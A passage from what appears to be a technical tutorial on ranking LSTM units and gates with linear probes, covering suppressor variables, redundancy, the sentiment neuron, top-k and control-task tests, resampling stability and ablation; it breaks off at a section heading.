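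A unit's scale affects its pattern as well as its weight. Haufe and colleagues stress that the formula uses covariance, not correlation, because a distractor lowers a unit's correlation with the target but leaves its covariance unchanged. In their simulation, plain covariances did as well as the patterns, while correlations reached only 0.87. But covariance depends on each unit's range, so in the toy cell during the wait, $c$ has a covariance of 2 with the stored bit and $h$ only 0.096. Computing the pattern on standardised units removes this dependence but lowers the scores of units that also carry other content.

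The method assumes that each unit's activation is a multiple of the probe's output plus a remainder uncorrelated with that output. Every linear probe has exactly one such decomposition, so the formula always returns an answer, even for a probe that has learned nothing. Haufe and colleagues suggest using the decoding accuracy to judge whether the pattern is worth interpreting. They also point out that a pattern can't separate correlated signals. If long sentences in the data tend to have plural subjects, the pattern for grammatical number will include units that track sentence length.

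A zero in the activation pattern doesn't prove that a unit lacks information. If the toy cell's target is whether it is recall time, $h$ has no covariance with the target, although its size gives the answer. Information can also be spread across units so that no single unit shows it. In the forget gate of Foo and Chang's regime-switching LSTM, the 32 units together explain 89% of the variance, but none has a correlation with the target above 0.03. For standardised data, the variance explained by least squares is the sum of each weight times that unit's correlation, so the weights must average at least about 0.9 in size. An activation pattern would show almost nothing in this gate, because the information is in the differences between units.

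Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection in *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction*. They trained two linear models to predict age from the brain scans of 2,600 people, forcing the weights to zero outside a box around the ventricles in one model and outside one hemisphere in the other. Both models' errors were within 6% of the unrestricted model's. The two activation patterns looked very similar and extended over areas where the models' weights were zero, because the weights affect the pattern only through the predictions.

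Mauri and colleagues conclude that the pattern is not a reliable guide to feature importance. They are right if importance means what the probe uses. A lasso probe for the stored bit can give $h$ zero weight, while the standardised pattern still gives $h$ and $c$ the same value. But that value correctly shows that $h$ carries the bit. A pattern helps locate information, but an analyst still needs the weights to see how the probe uses it.

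### Other importance scores also credit suppressors

Most alternatives to weights don't avoid suppression. These are several scores for the two-unit example with $v = 4$, where percentages refer to the target's variance:

| Score | Cell unit | Gate unit |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised weight | 2.24 | −2.00 |
| Lost with the unit at its mean, no refit | 500% | 400% |
| Lost with the unit dropped, refit | 100% | 80% |
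| Shapley share | 60% | 40% |
| Explained by the unit alone | 20% | 0% |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for many such scores in a similar two-feature problem with Gaussian noise. Shuffling a feature's values gives the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. The common attribution methods SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients do the same, as do counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest input change that would flip the decision.

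The activation pattern gives the suppressor a score of exactly zero, as do two other measures based on the model's average output at each value of a feature. Shapley values of $R^2$ give the suppressor some credit when they are computed by refitting a model for every subset of features, but none when they are approximated from the full model's weights alone.

Whether a non-zero score is a mistake depends on what the score is for. Wilming and colleagues tentatively define a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. By that definition, the gate should score zero. But the probe needs the gate, since the explained variance drops from 100% to 20% without it. It is a mistake, however, to conclude from the score that the gate contains the signal. Wilming and colleagues also note that real suppressors are rarely completely uncorrelated with the target, which makes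 the correct score unclear.

*Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) lists two further limits of activation patterns: they require a linear model, and they describe a whole dataset, not individual recordings. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, address both with a method called PatternLocal. Their example has two independent signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a distractor $d$. The model receives $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and has to predict the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The ideal classifier takes the sign of

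$$
(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3).
$$

The gradient of this product with respect to $x_3$ is $x_1 - x_2 - 2x_3$, which is rarely zero, so a gradient-based explanation assigns importance to the suppressor on nearly every input. PatternLocal first fits a linear approximation to the model around one input. It then regresses the features on that approximation's output, giving more weight to data near that input. In simulations of this example, the suppressor's score fell almost to zero. PatternLocal also consistently did better than other methods on a set of image tasks with known answers.

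Gjølbye and colleagues derive a score of exactly zero for $x_3$, but the score is zero only if the neighbourhood is wide enough to keep the data's correlations. In a very small neighbourhood, the features become nearly uncorrelated and the pattern reduces to the gradient. The example is relevant to LSTMs because their gates also multiply.

### Copies of a signal share the weight or lose it

Redundancy has the opposite effect. Suppose $k$ units are identical copies of a standardised signal, and the target is that signal. By symmetry, ridge regression gives every copy the same weight $w$. The condition $(\Sigma + \lambda I)w = s$ then becomes $(k + \lambda)\,w = 1$ for each unit, so

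$$
w = \frac{1}{k + \lambda} \approx \frac{1}{k}
$$

for a small penalty. With 50 copies, each gets a weight of 0.02, although any one of them determines the target.

Splitting weight among copies of a signal can rank a strong signal below a weak one. Suppose the target is $\text{A} + 0.1\,\text{B}$, where A and B are independent with unit variance, and A is copied in 50 units while B is in only one. A accounts for 99% of the target's variance, but with a tiny ridge penalty each copy of A has a weight of 0.02 and B has a weight of 0.1, so B ranks first. Scoring each component by the standard deviation of its contribution corrects this if all 50 copies are in the same component, because their combined contribution has a standard deviation of 1. If half are in $c$ and half in $h$, each component gets only 0.5 from A.

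The lasso has no unique solution for exact copies. Any non-negative weights with the right total give the same error and the same penalty, even if one copy has all the weight. In practice, the solution depends on the software. A common algorithm starts with all weights at zero and updates one unit at a time, so the first copy in the data gets the full weight and the others stay at zero. Which copy gets the weight can then depend on whether the analyst stacked the gates in the order $i, f, g, o$ or $i, f, o, g$. With near-copies, it depends on small amounts of noise instead.

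Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe both problems for brain recordings and suggest interpreting only the accuracy of models rather than their weights. For an LSTM, this means comparing the accuracy of separate probes, which give every copy of a signal the same score.

### Why LSTMs invite both problems

An LSTM produces suppressors through its own equations. The hidden state is $h = o\,u$, where $u = \tanh(c)$. If $o$ and $u$ vary a little around their means $\bar{o}$ and $\bar{u}$, then

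$$
u - \bar{u} \approx \frac{1}{\bar{o}}(h - \bar{h}) - \frac{\bar{u}}{\bar{o}}(o - \bar{o}).
$$

A probe that predicts the stored content from $h$ and $o$ therefore needs the output gate to correct for how far the cell was open. With $\bar{o} = 0.5$ and $\bar{u} = 0.6$, the raw weights are 2 for $h$ and −1.2 for $o$, even if the gate is independent of the content. The correction disappears if $\bar{u} = 0$, as in the toy cell, where the two bits are equally common. It is also unnecessary if the probe includes $c$.

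Recording several time steps creates another kind of suppressor. When the forget gate is near 1, the new content at step $t$ is approximately $c_t - c_{t-1}$. A probe for this content then gives $c_{t-1}$ a weight of −1, although $c_{t-1}$ contains none of it. Haufe and colleagues describe the same effect in brain recordings, where a classifier may subtract the activity before a stimulus from the activity after it.

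Copies of the same information are just as common, because the gates and the candidate share their inputs, the cell state changes slowly, and the hidden state closely tracks the cell state while the output gate barely changes. The previous hidden state also carries old cell content into the gates, so a probe can use the gates to cancel the same content in $c$.

Comparing separate and joint probes distinguishes redundant components from suppressors. The same comparison works for single units, using each unit's correlation with the target instead of a separate probe. If almost all the correlations are near zero but the probe is accurate, as in Foo and Chang's forget gate, there may be no meaningful way to rank single units.

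### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever reported the best-known case of a single LSTM unit with a dominant probe weight in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). They trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 cells to predict the next byte of text in over 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then ran it on labelled reviews, applied tanh to the final cell state, and fitted a logistic probe with an L1 penalty to predict whether each review was positive.

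One unit stood out, and a simple threshold on it classified a set of film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues inferred that this unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the model retained. They also fixed the unit at +1 or −1 at every step while the network generated text. In the samples they printed, the positive setting produced praise and the negative setting produced mostly complaints, with some praise. This is good evidence that the unit affects the output, although they reported no success rate.

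Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the inference about information. Using the weights that Radford and colleagues had released, they trained classifiers on all the units, on all except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone:

| Units given to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Short film reviews | Customer reviews | Long film reviews |
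|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Leaving out the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. Donnelly and Roegiest say that including it appears to hinder the classifier on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, but the difference there is only about two test sentences.

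They also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each. On the Stanford sentences, most of these classifiers beat the sentiment unit alone. A random set of 100 has only a 2.4% chance of including the sentiment unit, so the result must come almost entirely from other units.

The two sets of results are compatible, because many weak units can together match a strong one. Suppose each weak unit classifies sentiment with 55% accuracy and has independent Gaussian noise. Averaging 100 of these units reduces the noise by a factor of ten relative to the signal and raises accuracy to about 90%, slightly above the sentiment unit's 88.5% on the Stanford sentences.

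The L1 penalty can explain why the probe nevertheless singled out one unit. If all units are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, a weight of 0.83 on the sentiment unit moves the prediction as much as a weight of 0.08 on each of the 100 weak units. The L1 penalty is 0.83 for the sentiment unit alone and 8.0 for the weak units together. The L2 penalties are similar, at 0.69 and 0.63, so a ridge probe would probably have spread much of its weight over the weak units.

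The sentiment unit carries a lot of information about sentiment, and the L1 probe relies on it heavily. The reviews generated in the steering experiment suggest that the network uses it too. But the other units also carry most of the same information, so Radford and colleagues were wrong to infer that nearly all of it was in one unit. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's input, not from the running network, so their results don't contradict the steering experiment. Some of the information in the other units may have come from the sentiment unit, since every cell receives the previous hidden state.

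Their paper also shows how much the result depends on the time step. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier on final cell states fell from 92% to 52%. The accuracy of a classifier on cell states averaged over the whole sentence barely changed, going from 88% to 89%. This second classifier also had more units with large weights, so the single dominant unit appears partly because the first classifier reads only the last step.

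### Regressing the units on outside variables

Suppression and redundancy among units arise because the units compete to predict one target. An analyst can avoid this by reversing the regression, so that the outside variable predicts each unit separately. For one variable $y$, the slope for unit $j$ is

$$
\beta_j = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_j, y)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}.
$$

Regressing each unit on the true target, instead of on the probe's output, gives a version of the activation pattern. In the two-unit example, the slopes are 1 for the cell and 0 for the gate, and each of the 50 copies of a signal gets a slope of 1. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) adds that regressions in this direction support causal conclusions if the experimenter controls the outside variable. For an LSTM, that could mean changing the subject of a sentence from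 singular to plural and recording how each unit responds.

Nunes, Gerding and colleagues (2020), in *Long short-term memory networks and laglasso for bond yield forecasting*, applied a reverse regression to financial data. They trained an LSTM with three units to forecast the ten-year euro government bond yield from its own past values. They then used the lasso to predict each unit's hidden state and cell state from 159 economic and market variables at six daily lags, leaving out the ten-year yield itself. These are some of the largest weights for the hidden state, in absolute value:

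| Outside variable | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German 30-year bond future | 0.674 | 0.287 | 0.410 |
| 5-year euro swap rate | 0.398 | 0 | 0 |
| 5-year euro government yield | 0 | 0.221 | 0.202 |
| 30-year euro government yield | 0 | 0.450 | 0.168 |
| Spread between 10-year and 30-year euro yields | 0 | 0.264 | 0.214 |
| Gold futures | 0.193 | 0.012 | 0.004 |

Almost 80% of the variables that the lasso selected were the same for the hidden state and the cell state. Because of this overlap, more weight on $h$ would have left less for $c$ in an ordinary joint probe, and vice versa. Here $h$ and $c$ have separate regressions, so the overlap is visible.

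But the outside variables are now the predictors, and Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that weights in this direction are just as hard to interpret when the predictors are correlated. The five-year swap rate and the five-year government yield usually move closely together, and the lasso tends to keep one of two nearly identical predictors. So although the table seems to show that unit 1 follows the swap rate while units 2 and 3 follow the government yield, the units may not differ in this way at all.

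The LSTM that Nunes and colleagues studied received only past ten-year yields, so its units can reflect gold or German bond futures only as far as these are related to those yields. This qualifies their conclusion that information from outside the model can explain the LSTM's signals. The regression also left out the ten-year yield, but the 30-year yield and the spread between the ten-year and 30-year yields determine it exactly, and the lasso selected both for units 2 and 3.

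As a control, Nunes and colleagues replaced the outside variables with the same number of Gaussian random variables and repeated the regression 100 times. The real variables gave a significantly lower error, which rules out a fit by pure chance. But bond yields and the LSTM's states both drift slowly, so the test is easy to pass if the random values have no trend. Unrelated series with a similar drift would be a stricter control. Nunes and colleagues also plotted the gates over time but ran the regressions only on $h$ and $c$, so their weights don't rank the gates.

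## Testing the ranking on held-out data and against chance

The top-k test measures how well the highest-ranked units predict the target by themselves. The analyst ranks the units on the training sequences, refits the probe on only the top k, and measures its accuracy on test sequences, usually for several values of k. If the ranking is useful, the probe reaches high accuracy with few units. The analyst cannot check whether the ranking is the best possible one, because there are about $3 \times 10^{21}$ ways to choose just 10 units from 650.

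The ranking must not use the test data. Suppose an analyst has 100 independent recordings of 650 units, where the recordings contain only noise and the labels are chosen by coin toss. If the analyst picks the ten units most correlated with the labels across all 100 recordings, and cross-validates only the probe refitted on those ten, its accuracy will be about 80%, but on new recordings it would be 50%.

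### Keeping the top tenth of an LSTM's units

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues ran this test on LSTM states in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*. They fitted elastic-net probes for part of speech and other word labels to translation models and language models. They then kept only the top or bottom 10% of units, in two ways. In the masked version, they left the trained probe as it was and set all other units to zero. In the refitted version, they trained a new probe on the selected units. These are some of the accuracies for part of speech, in percent:

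| Network and language | All units | Top, masked | Bottom, masked | Top, refitted | Bottom, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| Translation, German | 93.6 | 65.9 | 15.7 | 91.4 | 77.1 |
| Language model, English | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 | 85.8 | 62.4 |
| Language model, German | 92.3 | 39.7 | 16.7 | 87.2 | 41.7 |

Masking makes the ranking look better than it is. The trained probe gave the bottom units small weights, so it is bound to do badly with those units alone. A probe refitted on only the bottom tenth of units in the English translation model still reaches 80.6% accuracy. Masking with zeros is also a poor choice for gates. If 100 forget-gate units average 0.9 and each has a weight of 0.1, setting them to zero shifts the prediction by 9. Setting them to their means avoids this shift.

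Always guessing a word's most frequent tag is right 91.6% of the time on the English data. The full language-model probe is only 1.3 points more accurate, and the probe refitted on the top tenth is less accurate than this simple rule.

### What each control rules out

Dalvi and colleagues compared the top units with the bottom ones, which is a lenient comparison for an LSTM ranking, because the bottom often includes gates that barely move. Other controls are stricter:

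| Control | What the analyst does | What it rules out if the real result is clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed ranking | Refits on the k lowest-ranked units | The order is worthless or backwards |
| Random rankings | Refits on k random units, many times | Any k units would do as well |
| Shuffled labels | Permutes the training labels, then ranks and refits | The procedure finds a signal in noise |
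| Untrained LSTM | Repeats everything on a network with random weights | The architecture and the input explain the result |
| Control task | Replaces the target with arbitrary labels tied to each word or position | The probe has only memorised words or positions |

If $m$ of $N$ random sets do at least as well as the top $k$ units, the p-value is $(m+1)/(N+1)$, so 500 sets can't give a value below about 0.002. The claim being tested determines where the random sets should come from. If the top 50 units all belong to the cell state, comparing them with random sets from all six components tests whether the cell state does better than the rest, while comparing them with random sets from the cell state alone tests whether they do better than other cell-state units.

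*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) runs a shuffled-label control by permuting the training labels and leaving the test labels unchanged. The paper also probes random projections of the hidden state onto 64 dimensions, but notes that these are not a chance baseline because they keep part of the original information. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a control in a video-language model that cannot fail, because the probed vector is the same for every example of an item and the score is therefore exactly 0.5. Probing an LSTM's initial cell state, which is normally zero for every sequence, would be uninformative for the same reason.

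The result of the untrained-network control depends on how much labelled data the probe is trained on. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained and untrained LSTMs using probes with one hidden layer. With all the labelled data, the untrained LSTM was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained one on part of speech and 8 points behind on a more detailed grammatical label. With 1% of the labelled sentences, it did worse than every trained LSTM and worse than guessing each word's most frequent tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes had memorised combinations of neighbouring words. In support, they found that neighbouring words were easier to identify from the untrained LSTM's states than from any trained one's.

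In other cases, training barely changes the probe's score. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probes a graph network that builds molecules. For drug-likeness, the probe scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy.

An analyst can check a ranking of gates and states by computing the same component scores on several untrained LSTMs. If the cell state ranks first in those too, its rank may come from the LSTM equations rather than from training.

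### Control tasks for words and positions

Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, list memorising as a pitfall of ranking units by probe weights. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring it with a control task, which gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used in the real part-of-speech task. A word keeps its tag wherever it appears, so a probe can learn the control task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

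They tested ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs that read the text in both directions. A linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer was almost identical on the real task, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the control task. This favours linear probes, although even a linear probe can memorise a good deal. Selectivity also changed the order of the layers:

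| Linear probe on | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The first layer is slightly more accurate, but the second is clearly more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe guess the tag. The same could be true of an LSTM's gates, which receive the current word directly. Qian and colleagues found that the input and forget gates predicted properties of the current word better than the cell state did. A control task would show how much of that advantage could come from memorising.

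*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task used to measure selectivity is too unlike a linguistic one, since a lookup table with no learned parameters solves it for every word in the training data. In real text, the same word can have different tags in different contexts. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probed model had random weights, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. It also varies in the table above, where every row uses the same probe. Low selectivity therefore means that a probe could have memorised the answers, but doesn't prove that it did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes.

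Targets that depend on the time step need a different control, because LSTM cells can count steps. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two such controls. The first gives all states at the same position one random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. The second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps each position's average label but breaks the link between labels and individual examples. A probe that beats the second control must be distinguishing between sequences at the same step.

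An analyst can also rank the units for the control task and compare the two rankings. If the top units are mostly the same, the original ranking may show which units identify words or positions.

### Three rankings, two probes and 156 comparisons

The top-k test has another weakness, which is that its result depends on the probe as well as the ranking. Omer Antverg and Yonatan Belinkov examined this in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, using three rankings of the 768 units in a layer of multilingual BERT, a Transformer:

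- The linear ranking sorts units by their mean absolute weight in a linear probe.
- The Gaussian ranking fits a normal distribution to the units for each label, then repeatedly adds the unit that most improves the resulting classifier.
- The class-mean ranking uses no probe. It scores unit $j$ by $r_j = \sum_{z,z'} \lvert q_j(z) - q_j(z') \rvert$, where $q_j(z)$ is the unit's average over words with label $z$.

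For a yes-or-no target, the class-mean score is proportional to the slope from regressing the unit on the target. It therefore avoids the problems of suppression and redundancy, but it depends on each unit's scale unless the analyst standardises the units first.

Antverg and Belinkov tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, drawn from nine languages, 13 attributes and three layers. They used each of the three rankings forwards and backwards, and added a random one. For each of these seven rankings, they fitted a linear probe and a Gaussian probe to the top k units, for k up to 150.

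With the same probe, the forward rankings did significantly better than the random one, which did better than the reversed ones, so all three ranking methods found informative units. But in about half of the 156 combinations, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. In some, the Gaussian probe with a random or reversed ranking eventually beat the linear probe with the linear ranking. In others, the units didn't fit a normal distribution and the Gaussian probe did so badly that, even with the Gaussian ranking, it lost to the linear probe with a random or reversed ranking.

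The first of two confusions that Antverg and Belinkov identify is treating the quality of a probe as the quality of its ranking. Earlier studies had tested each ranking with the probe that produced it. For a fair comparison, Antverg and Belinkov tested every ranking with the same probe. With the linear probe, the Gaussian ranking was better for small sets of units and the linear ranking was better for larger ones. The Gaussian probe was also less selective, so its high accuracy was probably due in part to memorising.

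The second confusion is between information a model encodes and information it uses. To separate them, Antverg and Belinkov shifted the top-ranked units from their average for one label towards their average for another while the model ran. They counted how often the predicted word changed only in the intended attribute, for example from "sleeps" to "slept". Once the effect had levelled off, the class-mean ranking had a higher success rate than the linear ranking in 19 of 24 combinations, usually with fewer units. The Gaussian ranking, which had done well in the probing tests, generally came last. They concluded that the class-mean ranking tends to select units the model uses.

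However, their experiment favours the class-mean ranking, because it shifts each unit in proportion to the difference between its class means, and that ranking puts the units with the largest differences first. Shifting the same number of units therefore moves the model's state further, which could raise the success rate even if the model used those units no more than others. When they set units to zero instead, they saw no clear differences between the rankings. This test was insensitive, though, since they could zero about 400 units in layer 2 without affecting the output. The advantage was also smaller in XLM-R, another multilingual Transformer, where the class-mean ranking was ahead in 11 of 24 combinations, behind in eight and level in five.

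These experiments all used Transformers, and there is no equally thorough comparison for LSTM gates. The LSTM translation models that Dalvi and colleagues studied show a similar gap between the information they encode and the information they use. The researchers compared the probe's ranking with a ranking of units by their highest correlation with any unit in separately trained networks. Removing the top units in the correlation ranking damaged translation more than removing the probe's top units.

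Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, studied LSTMs and GRUs trained to track a sequence of permutations. At one stage of training, the networks could tell apart 20 classes of state. Zhang and Li averaged a layer's state over each class, found the three to seven directions along which these averages differed, and copied only the components along those directions from one sequence into another. The later predictions followed the copied class 90.0 to 99.9% of the time. When everything else was copied instead, the predictions mostly followed the original class. Differences in class means can therefore locate information that a recurrent network uses, but the directions combine many units and don't rank gates.

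*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compares Transformer units selected by an L1 probe with those that each separate human from machine text well on their own. The two lists shared few units. For four of the text generators, keeping only the 58 to 74 units from the L1 probe lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 points. Keeping only the 238 to 784 individually best units lowered it by 0.52 to 6.90 points. A list of individually good units can contain many copies of one signal and miss others, so it can do worse in a top-k test even when every unit on it is informative.

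### Stability under resampling

A ranking can pass the top-k test and still change with each new sample of data. To measure this, the analyst draws whole sequences from the training set with replacement, repeats the scaling, fitting and ranking, and compares the rankings over many draws. Copies of a sequence must stay on the same side of any validation split. If the fit involves randomness, such as the order of training examples, the analyst should also repeat the fit with new random seeds.

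Rank correlation compares two complete rankings, but for 3,900 units it mostly reflects the thousands in the middle and at the bottom. Top-$k$ overlap counts the units that appear in the top $k$ of both rankings, the part people usually report. Two random lists of $k$ units out of $p$ share $k^2/p$ units on average, which is 13 for 100 units out of 768 and 0.6 for 50 out of 3,900. Another common measure is the Jaccard index, the number of units in both lists divided by the number in either.

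Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested an earlier claim that a handful of neurons in a language model signal when it is making up an answer. They fitted L1 probes to 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B, a Transformer, and refitted each probe on five resampled training sets:

| Question set | Neurons selected | Jaccard index between refits | Share also at the top of an L2 ranking |
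|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Two lists of equal length with a Jaccard index of 0.47 share about 64% of their neurons. Redundancy is a likely reason the lists differ, since 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the list. Cavus and colleagues concluded that the probes detect made-up answers but don't identify a unique set of neurons responsible for them. As a rule of thumb, they suggest treating a Jaccard index below 0.7 as a warning.

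Component scores also need intervals. The middle 95% of a component's scores across the resampled fits gives a rough interval, but ranking two components requires an interval for the difference between their scores. Suppose the cell state scores 0.50 and the forget gate 0.44, each with a standard error of 0.06. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.8 across refits, the standard error of the difference is 0.04. If weight shifts between the components from one refit to the next, so that the correlation is −0.8, the standard error is 0.11 and the order is very uncertain.

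An interval that excludes zero is weak evidence of a real signal for scores such as the norm, which are positive even when all the weights are noise. The analyst should compare these scores with scores from probes trained on shuffled targets. Resampling the data also doesn't measure variation between trained networks, so a claim about LSTMs in general needs several LSTMs trained from different random initial weights.

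### Neighbouring time steps and circular shifts

Neighbouring time steps in an LSTM are not independent, so ordinary significance tests on pooled steps are far too optimistic. Suppose a unit and an unrelated target both drift, and $a$ and $b$ are their correlations from one step to the next. If these correlations fade by the same factor at each further step, $n$ time steps are worth about

$$
n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1 - ab}{1 + ab}
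$$

independent ones when measuring the correlation between unit and target. For 2,000 steps, with $a = b$:

| Correlation from one step to the next | Effective number of steps | Standard deviation of chance correlations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 210 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 0.22 |

The last row corresponds to a cell whose forget gate stays at 0.99 and that receives unrelated input at each step. For such a cell, a correlation of 0.2 with a similarly slow target is unremarkable, but a test that assumes independence would put it nine standard deviations from zero.

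Shuffling the target step by step has the same flaw, because it turns a slow target into a jagged one. A circular shift instead moves the whole target by $s$ steps and wraps the end round to the beginning:

$$
y^{(s)}_t = y_{(t-s) \bmod n}.
$$

Circularly shifting the target keeps its slow drift but breaks its alignment with the network. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* used circular shifts in its analysis of brain recordings because random permutation failed to remove spurious slow correlations. According to the paper, the shifts may be too conservative if the slow changes are part of what the researcher wants to study.

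For an LSTM, the analyst shifts the target within each sequence, refits the probe, and recomputes the accuracy or component scores. With many sequences, each can have its own random shift, as each recording session does in *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales*. All the units must stay aligned with one another, so *Heterogeneous Medial Prefrontal Cortex Ensembles Exhibit Reproducible Internal Temporal Dynamics*, which shifts the neurons instead of the target, moves them all by the same amount. Shifting only the target also saves compute with least squares, because the analyst can reuse $\Sigma^{-1}$.

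The wrap creates a jump when the end of a sequence doesn't match its beginning, so the method is only approximate for series with a trend. *Tablet-Camera Iris Landmarks and EEG/PPG-Derived Arousal Indices During Naturalistic Reading* describes this problem and leaves out the shortest shifts, which barely change the alignment.

Circular shifts leave a target unchanged if it is constant within each sequence, such as the sentiment of a review, so the analyst can shuffle the labels between sequences instead. If the target depends on position, as syntactic depth does, exchanging whole label series between sequences of equal length is better because the null data keep the same relation to position. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* recommends mismatching whole trials in this way, but notes that ten trials allow at most 100 pairings.

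### Small effects in large samples

A negligible effect can be statistically significant even when the test is valid. With 100,000 independent recordings, a correlation of 0.01 has a p-value of about 0.002, although it explains only 0.01% of the variance. Cavus and colleagues report two examples. Switching off seven selected neurons in a medical version of Gemma lowered its accuracy from 48.6% to 47.7%, with a p-value of 0.026. The lists of ten neurons for TriviaQA and four for NQ-Open shared only one neuron, but that overlap had a p-value of 0.0001 because two random lists drawn from 348,160 neurons would almost never share any.

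For a top-k test, the gain in accuracy over random sets of the same size, reported with a confidence interval from resampled sequences, is more informative than the p-value. If the top 50 units reach 90% accuracy and random sets of 50 average 89.5%, the top-ranked units are only slightly more predictive than random ones, even if the p-value is very small.

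## Testing the ranking by changing the network

Held-out accuracy, random sets and shuffled labels all test a ranking on recorded activations, so they cannot show whether the LSTM uses the top-ranked gates or states. To test that, the analyst has to change their values while the network runs and measure how the output changes. The result depends on the replacement values, the inputs, and when the analyst measures the output.

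### Four operations that all go by the name of removal

Papers describe at least four different operations as removing a unit or a gate:

| Operation | What the analyst changes | What a loss of accuracy means |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping | The probe's input, but not the network | The probe has no other source for the information |
| Ablating | A value in the running network, replaced by zero, its mean or its value on another input | The trained network depends on the original value |
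| Clamping | A gate in the running network, held open, closed or at another chosen setting | The trained network needs the gate to take other settings |
| Retraining | The architecture, before training a new network | Training can't make up for the missing gate |

These operations give different results on the forget gate of the toy cell that stores one bit. Dropping the gate from the probe changes nothing, because its probe weight was already zero. Replacing it with its mean also changes nothing, because it is always 1. Clamping it at 0 for a single waiting step erases the bit. Retraining without it would do no harm, because removing the forget gate from an LSTM is equivalent to fixing it at 1. The tutorial *Understanding LSTM* (2019) explains that in the original design the cell's connection to itself had a fixed weight of 1, which the forget gate later replaced. Qian and colleagues followed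 this convention when they retrained their language model with each gate in turn fixed at 1. "Without the forget gate" can therefore mean either that the gate is fixed at 1 and the cell keeps its previous state, or that it is fixed at 0 and the cell loses that state.

A gate that a trained LSTM needs can look dispensable if the network is retrained without it. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) reports that LSTMs trained with only a forget gate got better results than LSTMs with all three gates on the five tasks it explores. An LSTM trained with all three could still fail completely if it lost its input and output gates after training, because its other weights were learned with those gates in place.

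Retraining a network without a gate can also remove more than the gate. Kavuncu and Hafez (2026), in *LSTM-UT*, added an LSTM-style cell to a Transformer block that runs repeatedly. They trained the model to compute up to 12 steps of Rule 30, a simple but chaotic rule for updating a row of binary cells. At 60 steps, the model got 99.7% of rows exactly right. Without the forget gate, it averaged 43.2% over five training runs. Some of those runs were still accurate at 60 steps, while at least one began to fail after 19.

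A version with no gates, whose memory decayed at a constant rate in each channel, got 99.98% of rows right. The task needed a memory that fades, and fixing the forget gate at 1 had removed the fading as well as the gate, so that test is not strong evidence that the task needed the gate itself. On a second task, which required the model to recall earlier rows, a gate that responded to the input helped, but no fixed decay did.

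### Zero, mean and resampled replacement values

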